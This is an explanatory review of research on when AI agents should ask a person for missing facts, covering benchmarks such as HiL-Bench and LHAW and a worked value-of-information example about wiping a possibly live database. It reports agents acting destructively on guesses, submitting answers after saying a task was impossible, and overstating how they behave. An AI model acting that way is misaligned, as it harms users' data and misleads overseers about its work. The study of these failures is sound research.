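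The best of 11 models, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 39.8% and Qwen3.6-Max 12.3%. Ambiguity was a large part of the difficulty, since Gemini scored 81.0% on unambiguous questions. Telling the models to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary raised the average score for ten of them from 28.6% to 33.7%. These models all date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

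Tao and colleagues then compared nine models at 146 ambiguous steps that all nine had reached. Agents that searched and then asked got past the step 93.4% of the time on average. Agents that guessed after three searches or fewer succeeded 56.5% of the time, and those that guessed after more than three searches succeeded 51.9% of the time. Guesses after more than three searches made up 52.7% of Hunyuan 3.0's attempts and 27.4% of Claude's.

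The researchers conclude that these agents had often noticed several candidates but did not ask the user about them. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that extra searching makes a guess worse. Agents may search longer on harder steps, which would lower their success rate anyway. The gap is also only 4.6 points, and it was reversed for one of the nine models. A safer conclusion is that the extra searches helped little or not at all.

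The advantage of asking is much larger, although the test favors asking. The simulated user always has the clue and gives it when the agent asks the right question, whereas a real user might not remember the prize. Most of the ambiguities also concern what the user means, so the results apply less directly to facts about a company's systems. Still, the agent can recognize either situation when its searches keep returning the same few possibilities and nothing it finds favors one over the others.

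The agents almost never asked the user anything before searching, which was usually sensible. If a search turns up two games, the agent can ask which one the user means, and that is easier to answer than a general request for more detail.

### When asking is quicker than looking

Sometimes an agent could find a fact for itself but would save a lot of work by asking. *Asking Before Acting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made this argument early on for agents that control robots. A robot in an unfamiliar building can open doors until it finds the kitchen, or it can ask where the kitchen is and skip tens of steps.

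They tested the idea on ALFWorld, the same household game that ACCORD used. They gave GPT-3.5 two worked examples in which an agent noticed that it didn't know where an object was and asked. Its success rate rose from 64% to 84% on familiar kinds of rooms and from 65% to 85% on new ones. Successful runs also fell from an average of 18.2 steps to 11.5, even though each question counted as a step. The number of physical actions fell from 13.1 to 6.3.

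Asking was unusually easy in this test because a language model with a list of every object's location answered at once, and a question counted against the agent no more than opening a drawer did. In a company, an engineer may take an hour to reply and lose concentration, while an agent can run ten database queries in a few seconds. The agent should therefore look up most facts that a quick read-only command can settle.

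Asking makes more sense when the search would be slow or expensive. An agent that needs to know whether a second backup exists might have to search hundreds of disks and cloud accounts, while the person who set up the backups could tell it that there is a copy on the archive server. The agent can then confirm that the copy is complete before it deletes anything.

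## Recognizing that only a person has the answer

After an agent has checked everything it can, it still has to recognize when it is missing a fact that only a person knows. Such a gap usually produces no error, unlike an attempt to open a settings file that doesn't exist. If a billing service still reads the old tables in shop_staging, for example, the command to delete them succeeds just as it would if nothing used the database. The plan can also look complete, because every step follows from something the agent has seen.

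*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents perform when different kinds of information are missing. It took 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions, and removed from the instructions the goal, the context (for example, which data to use) or the constraints (which actions and data were off limits). Five models attempted each version in four harnesses. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of the tasks and obeyed the constraints in 98.7% of runs. Without the goal, they completed only 13.8%, partly because some stopped to request information. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but obeyed the constraints in only 4.7% of runs. An agent can therefore work normally while violating a constraint that only the user knows.

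A record can also contain a value that looks like the answer and is wrong. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional company's records and wrote questions for which the most obvious record gives the wrong answer. One question asks what service credit the company owes a customer. The contract record lists 0%, but a salesperson promised a credit on a recorded call, and the right answer is 15%. The best of 12 agents was correct in 18 of 24 attempts. On the two hardest questions, all the agents together were correct in 1 of 84 attempts. These answers are not human-held facts, because a tool can return the recording. But if the salesperson had made the promise over lunch, the agent would see the same 0%, and no tool could show that it was wrong.

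### HiL-Bench

HiL-Bench, the test with the undefined "quick pit stops", examines this step in the most detail. Elfeki and colleagues chose 300 tasks that the best models could usually solve. In 150 of them, from SWE-Bench Pro, agents fix problems in real software projects. In the other 150, from BIRD, agents answer questions by writing database queries. Annotators then created 1,131 gaps, three to five per task. In 42% of the gaps a necessary value is missing, in 36% the request has several reasonable readings, and in 22% the instructions contradict each other.

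The agent discovers most of the gaps only during the work. For example, a user may ask it to filter schools by their "overall" rating, and the agent may then open the database and find seven similarly labeled rating columns.

The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the task's list of gaps. If the question targets a gap on the list, the tool returns the prepared answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve only one gap, and very broad questions count as irrelevant.

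Elfeki and colleagues wanted tasks that an agent could not pass by luck or by searching harder. Every gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, have one exact answer, and fit the task naturally. The answer had to be absent from everything the agent could read and too hard to guess, which ruled out common defaults such as retrying a failed request three times. Resolving one gap could not reveal another. They also ran reference models on each task. The models could pass at most 5% of the time without ask_human, and at least one had to pass about 90% of the time when given all the answers.

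Ask-F1 is a score that combines the precision and recall of an agent's questions. Precision is the share of questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8% (4 ÷ 50). Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%, whereas a simple average would be 44%. Ask-F1 therefore penalizes an agent that asks about everything. But it gives every gap the same weight, so a question about a date format counts as much as one that would prevent the loss of a database.

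The table shows results for four models from early 2026. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The table omits Ask-F1 because its published coding scores do not match the published recall and precision.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved with ask_human | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
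| Database | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% |

The share of solved tasks makes the agents look worse at noticing gaps than they were, because an agent must get every missing answer to solve a task. If an agent had a 62% chance of resolving each of four gaps independently, it would resolve all four in about 15% of attempts. Recall, the share of gaps resolved, is a better measure. On the database tasks, Claude and Gemini resolved about 60% of the gaps, and the two GPT models resolved far fewer. On the coding tasks, every model resolved less than 40%.

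The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked mostly relevant questions on the coding tasks, but only 1.5 per task, although the average task had 3.6 gaps. Claude asked 4.7 per task, and nearly three quarters were irrelevant.

Elfeki and colleagues think missing requirements are harder for models to detect in coding tasks than in database tasks, because models have learned so much ordinary programming practice that they fill the gaps with common patterns. Database tasks depend more on an organization's own definitions, for which a model has no obvious default.

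In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 could call ask_human during the database tasks but couldn't inspect the database, read the business documents or run queries, and its recall fell from 63% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request. As in DiscoBench, the agent often had to search before it could see the gap. A harness that allows questions only at the start would therefore prevent an agent from asking about most of these gaps.

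### Newer models and commercial harnesses

Elfeki and colleagues ran every model in the same research harness. In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in products that developers use. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Both products have tools for asking the user, but the agents rarely used them. In some cases, the product's harness discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started the implementation.

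The researchers then added the ask_human tool and detailed instructions on when to ask. Codex improved to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex responded most to being told that it must ask or fail the task, and its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per run. Claude Code responded more to being told that even implicit answers in the code were not good enough, which improved its score by 22%. The original instructions had let it skip a question if it could resolve the matter from the code, and it had apparently been treating patterns in the code as answers. Recall remained the main weakness in all the products.

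Codex's score changed greatly when its instructions demanded questions, and it found many of the gaps. This suggests that its default score depended on more than its ability to find them.

Models have improved a lot since then. On December 5, 2026, the online leaderboard for Elfeki and colleagues' test listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, Grok 4.7 at 76.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, with margins of error of four to five points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% and GPT-5.3-Codex 4.3%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved within three attempts. Older text on the same leaderboard lists Opus 4.6 at 24%, so the conditions have probably changed, and the new scores are not comparable with those in the table above. But the gap between old and new models on the current list is large enough to show that the early results no longer describe the best agents.

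The improvement may not carry over fully to ordinary use, because the prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when the environment does not contain the answer. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and Elfeki and colleagues found that training on such tasks improves scores, so some developers may have trained for this kind of test. Newer models have not always done better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT-5.5's 39.7%, although their margins of error overlap. The ranking gives only one number per model, so it does not show how many needless questions the top models asked.

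### Failing to notice and failing to ask

An agent that guesses may not have noticed that a fact was missing, or it may have noticed and continued anyway. The result can be identical, but the remedies differ. A better search for missing facts might help in the first case, but in the second the problem is how the agent acts after it notices.

Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs on HiL-Bench, and people checked samples of the classifications. The GPT models mostly failed to notice that they needed to ask. On the database tasks, at least three quarters of their reasoning failures came from consistently applying false beliefs, and access to ask_human made little difference. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called economic_resilience to find places with "stable economic conditions", although according to the documents that column did not exist in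 the production database.

The researchers report that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck or that the task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway. In one category of failures, it did this in 9 of 20 runs (45%) when it had no ask_human tool and in 8 of 20 (40%) when it had one. These runs show that the behavior occurs, but there are too few to tell how common it is.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found the same pattern in question answering, where the models took no actions. The models often recognized that a question was ambiguous when asked to judge it, but when simply given ambiguous questions to answer, they nearly always answered without asking what the user meant. Supplying relevant documents made them even less likely to ask. An agent that has just read a database's name, settings and connection list may be in a similar position, with plenty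 of material to support a guess.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They took 400 moments from the middle of runs in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a science game) and WebShop (a simulated shop). They replaced the user's task with "xxxx" but left the history, the current observation and the available actions. The prompt allowed the model to act or to ask the user a question. Five models each gave ten responses at every moment, and 83% of the 20,000 were ordinary actions.

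The researchers also used a language model to label whether each response acknowledged that the task was missing or unclear. The table shows the results for the shop.

| Model | Acted without a task | Share of those actions that acknowledged the gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 92.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.2% | 44.3% |
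| Qwen3-8B | 92.1% | 48.5% |

In one response, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was not stated. It then took its own recent selection of gray curtains as evidence that the user probably wanted gray, and bought them.

DeepSeek almost always noticed that the task was missing and acted anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely mentioned the missing task, but it may have noticed without saying so, since its visible analysis had a median length of 106 characters, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek.

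Not all the actions were mistakes, since an agent in ALFWorld or ScienceWorld can look around a room without knowing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol also acted in only 36.7% of its ScienceWorld responses. In the shop, though, nearly all the actions that DeepSeek and the Qwen models took after an acknowledgment depended on what the user wanted.

Agents were more likely to continue when the previous steps suggested the next one. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time in situations such as holding an object beside a shelf, but only 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a place. An agent that has listed the old tables and written the command to delete them also has an obvious next step, so it may be least likely to ask when a question would prevent the most damage.

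The researchers suggest that training may contribute to this. When they fine-tuned seven models on recorded runs, the models' attention to the task description fell overall, while attention to the latest observation rose. In most settings, the models also became more likely to repeat a recorded action after the researchers changed the task to make that action wrong. A model can learn to predict the next step from the steps before it, without using the user's request. The researchers then added a penalty for predictions that depended less on the task than they had before training. This raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%, but they did not measure whether it asked more questions.

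Other agents notice the problem after they have acted. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. It cancels the flight, finds no window seat and only then reports the problem, which leaves the traveler with no flight. The paper's test has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other. The best of 17 models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of the pairs. How well a model carried out tasks had little to do with how well it knew when to stop.

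### Detecting, asking and using the answer

An agent that asks may still ask badly or ignore the reply. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separately measured how well models detect that information is missing, ask for it, and use the answer. It tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are now mainly useful as a baseline.

GPT-4o wrote a vaguer version of each of 500 reports of software problems. It also played the user, with access to the original report and the locations of the files that needed changes. If a question went beyond these, it replied that it did not have the information.

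To test detection, the researchers gave agents either the original or the vague version and recorded whether they asked anything. An agent that always asked or never asked would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 74% of the time when the prompt merely allowed questions, and 89% of the time when the prompt called them critical to success. Under the second prompt, it failed to ask about 18% of the vague reports and asked needlessly about 3% of the complete ones.

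Stronger encouragement to ask questions did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the middle of three prompts, at 84%. With the strongest prompt, it asked questions about 36% of the complete reports. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about more than 90% of the complete reports under both of the stronger prompts. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement increased, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

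The test counted only questions asked in the first three turns. The HiL-Bench experiment suggests that this is too early to notice many gaps, although in this test an agent could often see from the start that the vague reports lacked information.

For the other two steps, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions per report and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0, but they obtained about the same amount of information, as measured by comparing the text before and after the replies. The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about what it did not show, such as how the software should behave. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the user did not know.

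With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the original reports. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. Some agents made little use of the answers. After the user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it would still search for them itself. It solved 52% of the problems when it had asked for file locations and 55% when it hadn't. As in DiscoBench, the simulated user was more cooperative than many real users.

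### From missing requirements to facts about the environment

The main objection to using these results here is that the tests mostly hide requirements, which the requester can settle by choosing, rather than facts, which the requester can get wrong. HiL-Bench also requires each answer to be too hard to guess. This excludes many of the facts that matter most before a deletion, such as whether a database is live, because the answer to a yes-or-no question is easy to guess. An agent that always assumed old staging databases were unused might be right most of the time and pass many tests that judge only the outcome, but it would eventually delete one that customers depended on.

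Facts about an environment also tend to come with partial evidence. A database called shop_staging with no current connections looks abandoned, whereas nothing in a HiL-Bench task indicates which answer is right. If agents guess missing requirements from common programming patterns, they will probably also guess a fact that they have some real evidence for. The percentages from HiL-Bench and Ambig-SWE therefore do not predict how often an agent will ask whether a database is live. Agents often have to explore before they can notice that information is missing, and they may continue without asking even after they notice. These two findings should also apply to facts about an environment, because they do not depend on what kind of information is missing.

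A few tests hide facts about the environment more directly. In the planning tasks by Tang and colleagues, some facts are missing because nobody wrote them down, such as a rule that the vans hold at most 60 crates. Others are missing because something has just happened, new information or a system update has not reached the records, or someone made a mistake. For example, the records still list one carer for routine nursing checks although the carer's certificate has lapsed. The agent sees a complete record, so it has no obvious reason to ask.

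In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) based a test on a real project at a large company, where an engineer had spent four months building a system that turns employees' questions into database queries. They gave a simulated customer 17 requirements from the project, covering the business, its data and how to evaluate the system. The agent received a vague request and had to interview the customer and write down what it learned. Some of the hidden requirements were preferences, but others were facts about the customer's situation, such as the hardware available and who could use which data.

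Across 15 models, the agents correctly recorded 60% of the hidden items. Claude Opus 5.5 recorded 81.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol 75.2%, while the open-weight models recorded between 42% and 49%. These scores are approximate because a language model did the grading and agreed with human reviewers on only 71% of the labels they checked. The agents also omitted from the final document 21% of the items the customer disclosed.

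A more detailed opening request did not reliably help the models get the missing information. Of 14 items missing from every version of the request, the Claude models obtained 71.4% by asking questions after the vaguest version but only 53.6% after the most detailed one. The other models obtained about 30% either way. The added detail may have made the Claude models less likely to look for what was still missing.

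The customer had also left six decisions open, such as when to start the timer that measures the system's speed, and the agent should have recorded these as undecided. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol asked about several of them, learned that the customer had never settled them, and recorded them that way. Noticing these gaps was easier than noticing one in the middle of other work, because the agent's whole job at that stage was to ask questions. An agent that is clearing out a database isn't prompted to stop and ask who uses it.

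## Weighing a question against a guess

An agent that notices a missing fact still has to decide whether to ask about it. The answer often only confirms what the agent would have guessed, but a wrong guess can do far more harm than a question. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can be used to compare asking with guessing.

### Value of information

The value of information is the difference between two expected losses. The first is the loss from the best choice the agent can make without the fact. The second is the loss if the agent learns the fact and then makes the best choice for each possible answer. If p(s) is the chance that the environment is in state s, and L(a, s) is the loss from taking action a in that state, then:

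value of information = minₐ Σₛ p(s) L(a, s) − Σₛ p(s) minₐ L(a, s)

In the first term the agent has to pick one action for all the states, while in the second it can pick a different action for each. The agent should ask if the difference between the two terms is greater than the burden of asking.

Suppose an agent has the job of wiping the database shop_staging and, after checking what it can, estimates a 3% chance that the database is live. Wiping a live database would lose people 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, of their time. Leaving the job undone would lose them 60 minutes, because someone would have to deal with the database later. Asking the engineer would take 25 minutes, including the time it takes to get back to other work. If the engineer says the database is live, the agent leaves the job undone.

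| Choice | Loss if live (3%) | Loss if unused (97%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe without asking | 6,000 | 0 | 180 |
| Leave the job undone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask, then wipe only if unused | 85 | 25 | 26.8 |
| Take a snapshot, then wipe | 130 | 10 | 13.6 |

Without the fact, the agent's best choice of the first two is to leave the job undone, which loses 60 minutes. If it knew the fact for free, it would lose 60 minutes in 3% of cases and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.8 minutes. Knowing the fact would therefore save 58.2 minutes on average, more than the 25 minutes lost by asking. An agent with nobody to ask should leave the database alone, since wiping it loses three times as much time on average.

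Asking first saves time overall, even though in 97 of 100 such jobs the engineer will say that the database is unused and the question will look like a waste of time. The 100 questions take 2,500 minutes, and the three jobs the agent leaves undone add 180. Wiping all 100 databases without asking would lose 18,000 minutes.

The best choice depends on p, the chance that the database is live. The expected loss is 6,000p from wiping and 25 + 60p from asking, so asking is better than wiping once p exceeds 25 ÷ 5,940, or about 0.42%. Asking is better than leaving the job undone until p reaches about 58%. The agent therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of p, because asking is the best of the three choices whether p is 1% or 50%.

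### Snapshots and wrong answers

The last row of the table adds a reversible step, which is to save a copy of the database, called a snapshot, before wiping it. Suppose the snapshot takes 10 minutes to make and cuts the loss from wiping a live database to 120 minutes, the time it takes to notice the problem and restore the data. The expected loss is then 10 + 0.03 × 120 = 13.6 minutes, about half that of asking. With these figures, the snapshot is the best of the four choices whenever the chance that the database is live is between about 0.17% and 25%.

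So far the example assumes that the engineer is always right. Suppose the engineer calls a live database a test database 5% of the time, and the agent then wipes it. The expected loss from asking rises to 25 + 0.03 × (0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 6,000), or about 35.7 minutes. Asking is still better than wiping without asking or leaving the job undone. But leaving the job undone now becomes better than asking when the chance that the database is live exceeds about 10%, instead of 58%. When the database is probably live, an engineer's word that it is only for testing may not be enough to justify wiping it.

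A 5% error rate may be optimistic. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), pairs of people played a version of Battleship in which one player asked yes-or-no questions and the other answered while looking at the full board. The answers were right 92.5% of the time. Some questions were vague or depended on earlier ones, but the players answering could see the board, while an engineer has to remember what a database is for.

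### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the agent puts the chance that shop_staging is live at 0.1%, because the name contains "staging" and no programs are connected. It estimates an expected loss of 6 minutes from wiping the database immediately, about 10 from taking a snapshot first, and about 25 from asking, so it wipes the database without asking or taking a snapshot. If 3% of databases that look like this one are live, the true expected loss from wiping it is 180 minutes. In that case, the agent calculated correctly from a bad estimate, and it could not have found the error by checking its calculation.

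The GPT models in HiL-Bench made a similar mistake when they acted confidently on false beliefs. An agent that is sure of the answer expects to gain almost nothing by asking, so telling it to weigh asking against guessing more carefully won't help.

An agent can also underestimate the loss. If it thinks that wiping a live database would set the user back 600 minutes instead of 6,000, then at a 3% chance of being wrong, the expected loss appears to be 18 minutes for wiping and 26.8 for asking. The snapshot, at 13.6 minutes, still has a smaller expected loss than wiping. At PocketOS, the deletion also removed the backups. An agent that didn't know this would happen would have underestimated the damage even if it had correctly estimated its chance of being wrong.

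The calculation also leaves out any possibility the agent hasn't thought of. If the agent that deleted 48,000 files never considered that some folders might be links, its calculation could not have included that risk.

A developer can reduce these errors by setting a minimum probability in the harness, for example by treating every database as at least 1% likely to be live unless a complete record shows otherwise. At 1%, the expected loss is 60 minutes for wiping and 25.6 for asking, so the agent would ask or take a snapshot. Another rule, minimax regret, needs no probabilities because it picks the option whose worst-case shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Tang and colleagues instead use regret to label the hidden facts in their planning tasks. A solver computes the labels, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking, but the solver needs the true conditions, which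 an agent at work doesn't have.

### From calendars to language models

Researchers had applied this reasoning to software long before language models could act as agents. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. "Mixed initiative" means that either the user or the software can start an action. LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something, based on the text of the message. It then compared the expected utility, or benefit, of acting, asking and doing nothing. For acting, this was:

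expected utility = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

This gives two thresholds. LookOut did nothing when p was low, asked when it was in the middle, and opened the calendar when it was high. The database example also has two thresholds, but the actions come in the opposite order because p there is the chance that acting is a mistake.

Horvitz also let the values change with the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then require a higher probability before it acts. Users could set the two thresholds instead of assigning a value to every outcome, and a company could set them for its agents. But the only unknown in LookOut was what the user wanted, which the user could settle, and its worst mistake was opening an unwanted calendar window.

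*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) comes closer to the problem of facts that a person knows and the agent cannot observe. The robots moved around a building and could lose track of where they were. A person in a nearby office could tell a robot its location, but did not tell it where to go next. The researchers treated people as sources of observations, each with an availability (the chance that the person replies), an accuracy (the chance that a reply is right) and a cost of asking.

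In the database example, if the engineer replies only 70% of the time and the agent otherwise leaves the job undone, the expected loss from asking rises from 26.8 to about 36.8 minutes. This assumes, as Rosenthal and colleagues do, that an unanswered question adds no loss of its own. That is optimistic, since the engineer may have read the question and the agent may have waited an hour for a reply.

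They also point out that a robot can average out some of a noisy sensor's error by taking a second reading, but asking the same person again does not produce a new observation. An agent that doubts an engineer's answer should look for other evidence or ask someone else.

In this method, the robot learns each person's availability and accuracy as it works. In a simulation, two people were available 70% and 40% of the time, and the robot estimated 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs. An agent in a company won't ask one engineer thousands of questions, so it would have to rely on rougher estimates.

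Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used the value of information to choose between questions. They give the example of someone who posts a request for help with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system. Asking which version the person uses is better than asking about their wifi card, which is unlikely to matter. It is also better than asking whether they use one exact version, because "no" would reveal little. The method scores a question q about a post by considering every possible answer a:

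score(q) = Σₐ P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

P is the probability of the answer, and U measures how useful the post would be with the answer added. Neural networks estimated both. They were trained on about 77,000 posts from technical help sites, each with a question and an answer. For a new post, the system ranked the questions people had asked about the ten most similar posts.

The score measures how much an answer would complete the post, but not what happens if the helper guesses wrong. It also includes no penalty for asking, so an agent can use it to rank questions but not to decide whether to ask any of them.

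A related method picks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty. Grand and colleagues used this method in their Battleship game, where the best question has about equal chances of "yes" and "no". Their program then asked it only if the answer would raise the chance of a hit on the next shot enough to justify the delay. Together with a better way of choosing shots, this raised the share of games that Llama 4 Scout won against people from 8% to 82%.

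Reducing uncertainty is a poor way for an agent at work to judge which fact matters most, although it is a good goal in Battleship, where every question is about the same board. If the chance that a database is live is 3%, asking whether it is live gives only about 0.19 bits of information. Asking which of two equally likely date formats the user prefers gives a full bit, even though a wrong guess might take a minute to fix.

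In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a method for deciding when a language-model agent should ask the user a question. It compares the expected gain from asking, given how serious a mistake would be, with the effort required of the user. They argue that a fixed confidence threshold, such as asking whenever the model is less than 80% sure, needs tuning for every task and ignores the stakes. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. It still depends on the model's own estimates of what is likely.

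### How much success questions restore

The worked example uses invented numbers, but in *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what agents actually gained from asking questions. They took tasks that agents could at least partly complete, removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and ran agents on the altered tasks. They kept 285 of these, drawn from three tests: MCP-Atlas, which has agents use a range of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, the source of HiL-Bench's coding tasks. A simulated user answered questions about the missing information and told the agent to use its best judgment on anything else.

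The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the models tested.

| Test | Full instructions | Information removed | Removed, but agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking questions restored a little over half of the lost success on MCP-Atlas, about a third on SWE-Bench Pro and a fifth on TheAgentCompany. The MCP-Atlas figure is the most reliable, because that test has exactly one altered version of each original task. TheAgentCompany's results come from many versions of only 13 tasks.

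These averages include agents that rarely or never asked. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its success rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All the models date from 2025, so newer agents may do better.

Asking helped mostly on tasks where the missing information decided the outcome. Pu and colleagues identified these tasks by running agents repeatedly. On the 50 such tasks from MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% when it could not ask questions and 70% when it could. On 30 tasks where agents sometimes succeeded anyway, it improved only from 73% to 77%. On the 20 tasks where agents reliably inferred what was missing, GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, though this is a difference of only two tasks.

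They also divided the gain by the number of questions. On the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each solved 32 more tasks when they could ask. Sonnet asked 186 questions, or about six for each extra task it solved. GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480, or about 15. This measure understates the value of a question, because it counts the questions from all three attempts but credits each task only once.

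Pu and colleagues did not assign a value to the user's time. At the 25 minutes assumed above, Sonnet's questions would take about 145 minutes of that time for each extra task completed, and GPT-5.2's about 375. Neither would be worth it if a failed task only meant an hour's work for someone, but both would be well worth it if a failure destroyed a live database. We therefore can't tell from the number of questions alone whether an agent asks too many.

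In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was told how busy the user was. When the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a failure, it asked 124 questions and its progress rose by 16.7 points. It got about two thirds of the benefit with less than half the questions, which suggests that it could tell to some extent which questions mattered most, although it also gave up some useful ones.

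As in most of the tests above, the missing information was part of the instructions, and the simulated user always had it. Pu and colleagues leave missing information about the environment to future work. Their results show that the value of a question varies greatly between tasks, but include no figure for asking whether a database is live.

### Stating an assumption and carrying on

An agent can avoid interrupting the user by making a guess, stating it and continuing. AgentHabit, a study of everyday tasks by Song and colleagues, includes this among five ways of handling missing information. The agent can also ask and wait, ask while it continues, continue with an unstated assumption, or silently omit the part that depends on the missing information. A language-model judge classified how the agent responded to the first missing fact that could change the result.

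Models overreported how often they state their assumptions. When the researchers asked 14 models how they typically behave, 62.1% of the answers were that they continue with a stated assumption. In the tasks, the same models did so 35.5% of the time on average. A developer who wants to know how an agent handles missing facts should therefore look at its runs instead of asking it.

The habit was also hard to change with instructions. Song and colleagues told two Gemma models to handle missing information in whichever way they used least. The larger model did so in 11.6% of cases, up from 1.6%, and the smaller one did not change. By contrast, instructions to use more decorative symbols worked almost every time.

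Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, examined whether stated assumptions lead to better results from deep research agents, which search many sources and write a long report. To learn what people leave out, they collected 176 cases in which researchers had added information to a question after an unsatisfactory report. They then took questions from three existing tests and removed the same kinds of detail: limits such as a place or period, precise technical terms, and preferences about the answer.

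With all these details removed, average scores for how well the reports answered the original question fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test. The reports' citations did not become significantly less accurate, so a reader could check every citation in such a report without discovering that it answers a different question. In one case, the full question was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, the report shifted toward patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

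The agents rarely asked. Even with all the details removed, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of its runs, and two smaller agents asked in 2% or fewer. They stated an assumption in 6% to 51% of runs, depending on the agent and the test, and otherwise mostly answered as if nothing were missing.

In three of the four conditions, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no awareness of the gap. This does not show that stating an assumption makes a report worse because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may state assumptions mainly when a question is very unclear, and miss gaps small enough to fill correctly by guessing.

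The test also could not measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it, because the report was scored before anyone could respond. In one case, the researchers replaced the name of a species with "a fungus". The agent wrote that it would interpret the question as about two related kinds of system, and scored 0.25 instead of 0.75. A user who had a particular species in mind could see the mistake at once, name the species and run the search again.

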